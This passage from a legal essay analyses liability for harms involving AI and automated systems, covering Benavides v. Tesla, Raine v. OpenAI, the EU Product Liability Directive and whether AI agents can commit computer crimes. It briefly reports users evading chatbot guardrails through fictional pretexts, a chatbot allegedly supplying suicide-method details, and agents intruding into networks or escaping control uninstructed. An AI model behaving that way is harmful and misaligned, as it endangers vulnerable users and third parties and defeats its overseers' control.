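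States also disagree about whether a careless defendant can owe less because someone else did the harm deliberately. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman had shot a customer in a store's car park, and Florida's highest court refused to let the defendants reduce their liability for poor security by blaming him. Florida's legislature reversed that rule for property owners in 2023. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California appeals court accepted a jury's decision to put 75 percent of the fault on a man who attacked a bar's customer and 20 percent on the bar. A supplier that failed to prevent deliberate misuse could therefore owe very different amounts in different states.

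### Missing safeguards and bypassed ones

Qi and colleagues contrast two companies. One releases a model without guardrails, and the model's failure causes harm. With some caveats, a US court could hold that company liable. The other company follows best practice, but users bypass its guardrails and use the model to do harm. The bypass might break the causal link between the company and the harm, even though the company's security failed. The company could also point out that the industry has no settled practice for preventing such attacks. Qi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the security of AI in operation.

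The contrast is sensible, but the company with guardrails has a stronger defence than causation, which is that it took reasonable care and a determined user bypassed its guardrails anyway. Under the Restatement's exception, a jailbreak wouldn't excuse a careless developer, because jailbreaks are among the things guardrails are supposed to prevent. If any bypass broke the causal link, a flimsy guardrail would protect a company in court as well as a strong one. A defence based on reasonable care requires the company to show how good its guardrail was.

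Since 2020, courts have gained more material for judging what a careful developer does. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, the EU's code of practice and the developers' own safety frameworks all describe tests and safeguards. These documents do not determine who is liable, but a plaintiff's lawyer can now ask why a company skipped a test that its competitors perform. Developers can less easily argue that nobody knows what good practice is, though the legal standard is still unsettled.

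*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes that an AI system would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Suppose doctors working alone cause 10 overdoses per 10,000 orders, other AI assistants cause 2 per 10,000, and each group handles 100,000 orders. The combined rate is 6 per 10,000, so an assistant that causes 4 per 10,000 passes. If the other assistants later handle 900,000 orders at the same rate while doctors alone still handle 100,000, the combined rate falls to 2.8 per 10,000, and the same assistant fails. Diamantis counts this rising standard as an advantage.

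The proposal suits accidents better than misuse. The number of people who poison somebody with a chatbot's help depends partly on how many people try, and it is not obvious which human activity to use as the comparison.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

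Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla told drivers to keep their attention on the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. In engineering terms, they were saying that Tesla should have enforced the operational design domain instead of merely describing it to drivers.

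On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by a law firm that represents defendants, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable in a wrongful death case tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

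McGee's misuse therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not end its liability. The verdict makes sense if drivers predictably stop watching the road when a car seems to drive itself. It is weaker evidence about liability when drivers deliberately trick a car's attention monitor, and weaker still when people use a product to commit a crime.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed, and business groups filed briefs supporting it in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending and objected that the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with "non-standard" features. Manufacturers need to know in advance what the law requires, and a jury that has just heard about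 a death may overestimate how obvious a safeguard was. But a rule that required only standard features would let an entire industry avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges the $200 million award in particular. Punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, so the group's most relevant argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Its lawyer also points out that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, but the jury's percentages compare only how much each party contributed to the crash.

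### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in them and offered to help him write a note. They say his death was a predictable result of how OpenAI designed the product.

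According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the teenager's parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the parents could use it to argue that a safer design was practical.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to ThePrint, the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI says he got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a character, and argues that he broke its terms of use. In its filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended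 use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI's list contains several separate defences. In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict product liability only if it was so extraordinary that the supplier could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will probably find this hard to prove, because it is not extraordinary for a distressed teenager to confide in a chatbot, and its rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that it expected such use. A jury could still assign part of the fault to Raine, but it would have to judge him against a reasonably careful person of his age.

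Causation may be harder for his parents to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. OpenAI could also use evidence that Raine was already at risk to argue that he might have died even without ChatGPT. The 100 referrals could help OpenAI by showing that it had a safeguard, but the parents can ask why the conversations continued after the system had detected the danger so many times.

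The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated it with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused all of them until a judge was assigned to manage the group. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Swift's (2026) *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers said at a July hearing that about two dozen such suits could soon become 50 or more. The judge was still planning how to proceed and had not yet turned to whether OpenAI was liable, and the litigation could last for years.

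### Users accused of harming other people

In other lawsuits, the injured person never used the chatbot. These cases are closer to those of the poisoner and the nephew, whose victims had no say in what the chatbot was asked. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that the plaintiffs are applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation, in which dangerous conversations allegedly result in harm.

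One suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in April that the suit could proceed without waiting for similar cases in state court. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. In November, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss claims over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

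A related dispute is whether an AI company must warn people about a dangerous user. In 1976, California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues courts should not hold it to this standard.

OpenAI's position is reasonable for automatic warnings. The company said ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. A detector that flagged one harmless user in 1,000 would flag about 700,000 people, and reporting them all to the police would be useless and cruel. But if an employee has read a specific, credible threat against a named person, the company's situation looks much more like the therapist's. A court could impose a duty in that case without requiring the company to report every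 automatic warning.

Courts can also intervene before deciding who is at fault. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked for about three weeks, until the next hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

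Directive 2024/2853 sets common rules for product liability in the EU. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

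Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release
- other products that people can be expected to use with it
- safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety

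The directive's explanatory notes say that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and mention users who lose concentration. This would cover the father who entered his daughter's weight in pounds. It might also cover a driver who looks for his phone, although a court could find that unreasonable at 62 miles per hour.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The explanatory notes give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault, for instance by carelessly failing to install a security update.

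Suppose again that the loss is $1 million and the company's share of the fault is 20 percent:

| Who is responsible for the other 80 percent | Where each party pays only its own share | Under the EU directive, if the product was defective |
|---|---|---|
| A careless third party | The company pays $200,000 | The company pays $1 million and may try to recover some of it |
| An intruder | $200,000 in some US states, $1 million in others | The company pays $1 million and may try to recover some of it |
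| The injured person | $200,000, or nothing in many US states | A court may reduce the payment or refuse it |

Under the EU's rule, McGee's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims in the Benavides case. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation, though the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages and European courts usually award much less.

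The 1985 directive had a similar rule on third parties. The important change is that the rule now clearly applies to software with weak security. As long as manufacturers control a product, they also remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates or by failing to supply the security updates it needs. A model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, and neither the developer nor the product company can exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

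To prove that a product was defective, the victim must show that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A successful attack alone doesn't prove this. However, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The chatbot that repeated the forger's false leaflet was probably defective, and the forger's dishonesty would not reduce the developer's liability. The chatbot that correctly answered the nephew's question was probably not defective. The poisoner's case is uncertain, because it depends on how much resistance to rewording the public is entitled to expect.

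### Can an AI agent commit a computer crime?

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it to recover the cost of an intrusion by an AI agent. It might instead turn to laws against computer intrusion, but liability under these generally depends on what a person intended or knew. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if the person knows that the access is unauthorized.

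Somebody who orders an agent to break into a hospital's network has committed a crime, using the agent as a tool. If the same person gives the agent a harmless task and it breaks in without being told to, the person probably lacks the intent the crime requires. Prosecutors can't charge the agent instead, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The agent's written plans may be good evidence of how the intrusion happened, but they don't show what its operator intended.

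The hardest case is an operator who learns that an agent is inside somebody else's computer and lets it continue. A prosecutor could argue that the operator intended the access from that moment. Knowing that agents had escaped before is weaker evidence of intent, because it suggests that the operator was careless or reckless about another escape rather than that they meant to enter a particular network. The US law on computer intrusion punishes some reckless damage, but only when it follows intentional access.

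Victims can also sue under the US law, but it bars claims based on negligent software design. For those, they would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, but in such cases US courts often refuse compensation for financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a wider duty of care for economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. An agent that breaks into a company's servers fits this description well. The proposal would let the victim recover its costs without proving that the developer wanted the attack or that the agent has intentions in the human sense.

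A legislature could go further and make developers liable for harm their agents cause, as employers are for harm their employees cause, even when the developer was not careless. That would compensate more victims. But it could also make a developer pay for harm caused by an agent that a customer had modified and deployed, so the law would have to specify who counts as the employer.

### Moral crumple zones

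Suppliers often say that a human was in charge. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that this person may be blamed for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the legal and moral blame, protecting the system and the companies behind it.

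One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, and operators thought it had closed. Another example is Air France flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over after the autopilot shut off. Blaming the operators or the pilots for "human error" leaves out the people who designed the panel and the handover.

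The doctor who ordered 420 milligrams is in a similar position. The suppliers could point to her licence and her approval of the dose, but the assistant never showed her the weight it had used. Requiring a professional to review every answer could make this worse if the rule mainly gives people someone to sue.

If a reasonable doctor could not have detected the error, the doctor was not negligent, and the baby's family must seek compensation from the hospital or the suppliers or go uncompensated. Elish's warning is therefore a reason to examine the other parties' conduct as well as the operator's.

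Operators can still be at fault. McGee could see the road until he chose to look away, and Autopilot did not force him to search for his phone at that speed. The jury could reasonably give him most of the blame and still find Tesla partly responsible. The nephew deserves nearly all the blame for robbing his aunt, because he knew what he was doing and the chatbot did not mislead him.

A fair division of liability depends on what the operator could see, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to intervene. The doctor had the authority to reject the dose and probably had time to check it. If the screen had shown "42 kg" beside the suggestion and she had approved it for a baby anyway, a jury would have good reason to hold her largely responsible.
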